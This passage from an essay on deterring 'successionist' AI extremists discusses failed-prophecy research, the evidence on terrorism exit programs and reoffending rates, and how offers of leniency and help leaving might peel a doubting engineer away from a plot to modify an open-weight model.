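According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. He also doubts that flaws in one study much weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Both points are reasonable. People can drop a prediction and keep the worldview behind it, and dissonance may still help explain why some AI developers become successionists.

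Martin's group was also tiny, so other cases matter more. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2023) argues that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find and study. In the published cases, the most common outcome was the end of the group. Groups that based their predictions on the Bible or another widely accepted authority did better than those that relied on a leader's personal revelations.

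Failed predictions don't usually strengthen a group, so officials should worry more about the period before the deadline, when a leader may try to make the prediction come true. A successionist forecast may also never clearly fail. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in the promised year but AI keeps improving quickly, believers can reasonably say it is only late.

### Whether exit programs work

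Exit programs offer counseling, job training, housing or help with family ties to people leaving violent groups. Governments often judge these programs by how many participants reoffend, but published rates vary widely. Altier and Boyle found that people in the autobiographies they studied returned to terrorism after 64 percent of the periods of involvement that ended in prison and 58 percent of those that ended voluntarily. They put the rate below 7 percent among people released after convictions for jihadist terrorism in the United States and Britain. A Combating Terrorism Center article covering more than 500 people convicted in Belgium also found a low rate.

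If the 87 people in the autobiographies had 185 periods of involvement in terrorism, 98 of those periods must have been returns. The autobiographies exaggerate how often people return, because those with long and eventful careers in terrorism are more likely to write about them. The prison figures may understate it, because many former prisoners had been free for only a short time and were under close supervision, and because the figures leave out anyone who returned without getting caught.

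Low reoffending doesn't prove that a program worked. Suppose half of a group of prisoners volunteer for one, and 4 percent of the volunteers would reoffend without it, compared with 16 percent of the others. Even if the program did nothing, it would appear to cut reoffending by three-quarters. A fair test would assign people at random, but to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 7 to 3.5 percent, it would need roughly 640 people in each of two groups. That total of about 1,280 is more than twice the size of the Belgian study, if that study had just over 500 people.

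Participants can also pretend to be rehabilitated. Usman Khan went to prison in 2012 for his part in a bomb plot, and some people considered him a "poster boy" for rehabilitation. In November 2019, less than a year after his release, he killed two people near London Bridge. The Lowy Institute observes that no system can perfectly tell feigned rehabilitation from real rehabilitation. The University of Bristol's *Deradicalization and the London Bridge attack of 29 November 2019* argues that one attack doesn't discredit rehabilitation, because nobody can count the attacks it has prevented. This is true, but it also makes it hard to show that the programs work.

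The evidence on who returns is better. *Returning to the Fight* (2021), which uses the same autobiographies, found that people who kept their radical beliefs or their contacts with active members were more likely to return. Marriage, children and jobs gave little protection in the short term once the researchers took beliefs and contacts into account. People can leave without changing their minds, but those who do change them are more likely to stay out. Return rates were lower when a whole group chose to disarm, as the Gamaa Islamiyya did. If an AI group existed mainly in a chat room, members could easily leave and rejoin.

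### Exit as the missing offer

Deterrence has to offer people something for refraining, and help leaving the group can be that offer, at least for those who want a life outside it. If the ten people planning to modify an open-weight model included an engineer with doubts, a government could offer him leniency, protection and help finding work, without asking him to stop believing that machines will replace humanity. Such an offer raises *R*, the value of refraining.

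However, Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan cite research suggesting that amnesty helps only people who are already thinking of leaving. The government could also seem to reward people for joining a plot if it treated former plotters better than people who had never joined one.

For a founder who wants only the catastrophe, *R* stays close to zero because he has no use for a job, a pardon or new friends unless he starts to want something else. Offering a way out would therefore not deter him directly, but it might persuade his engineer to leave.
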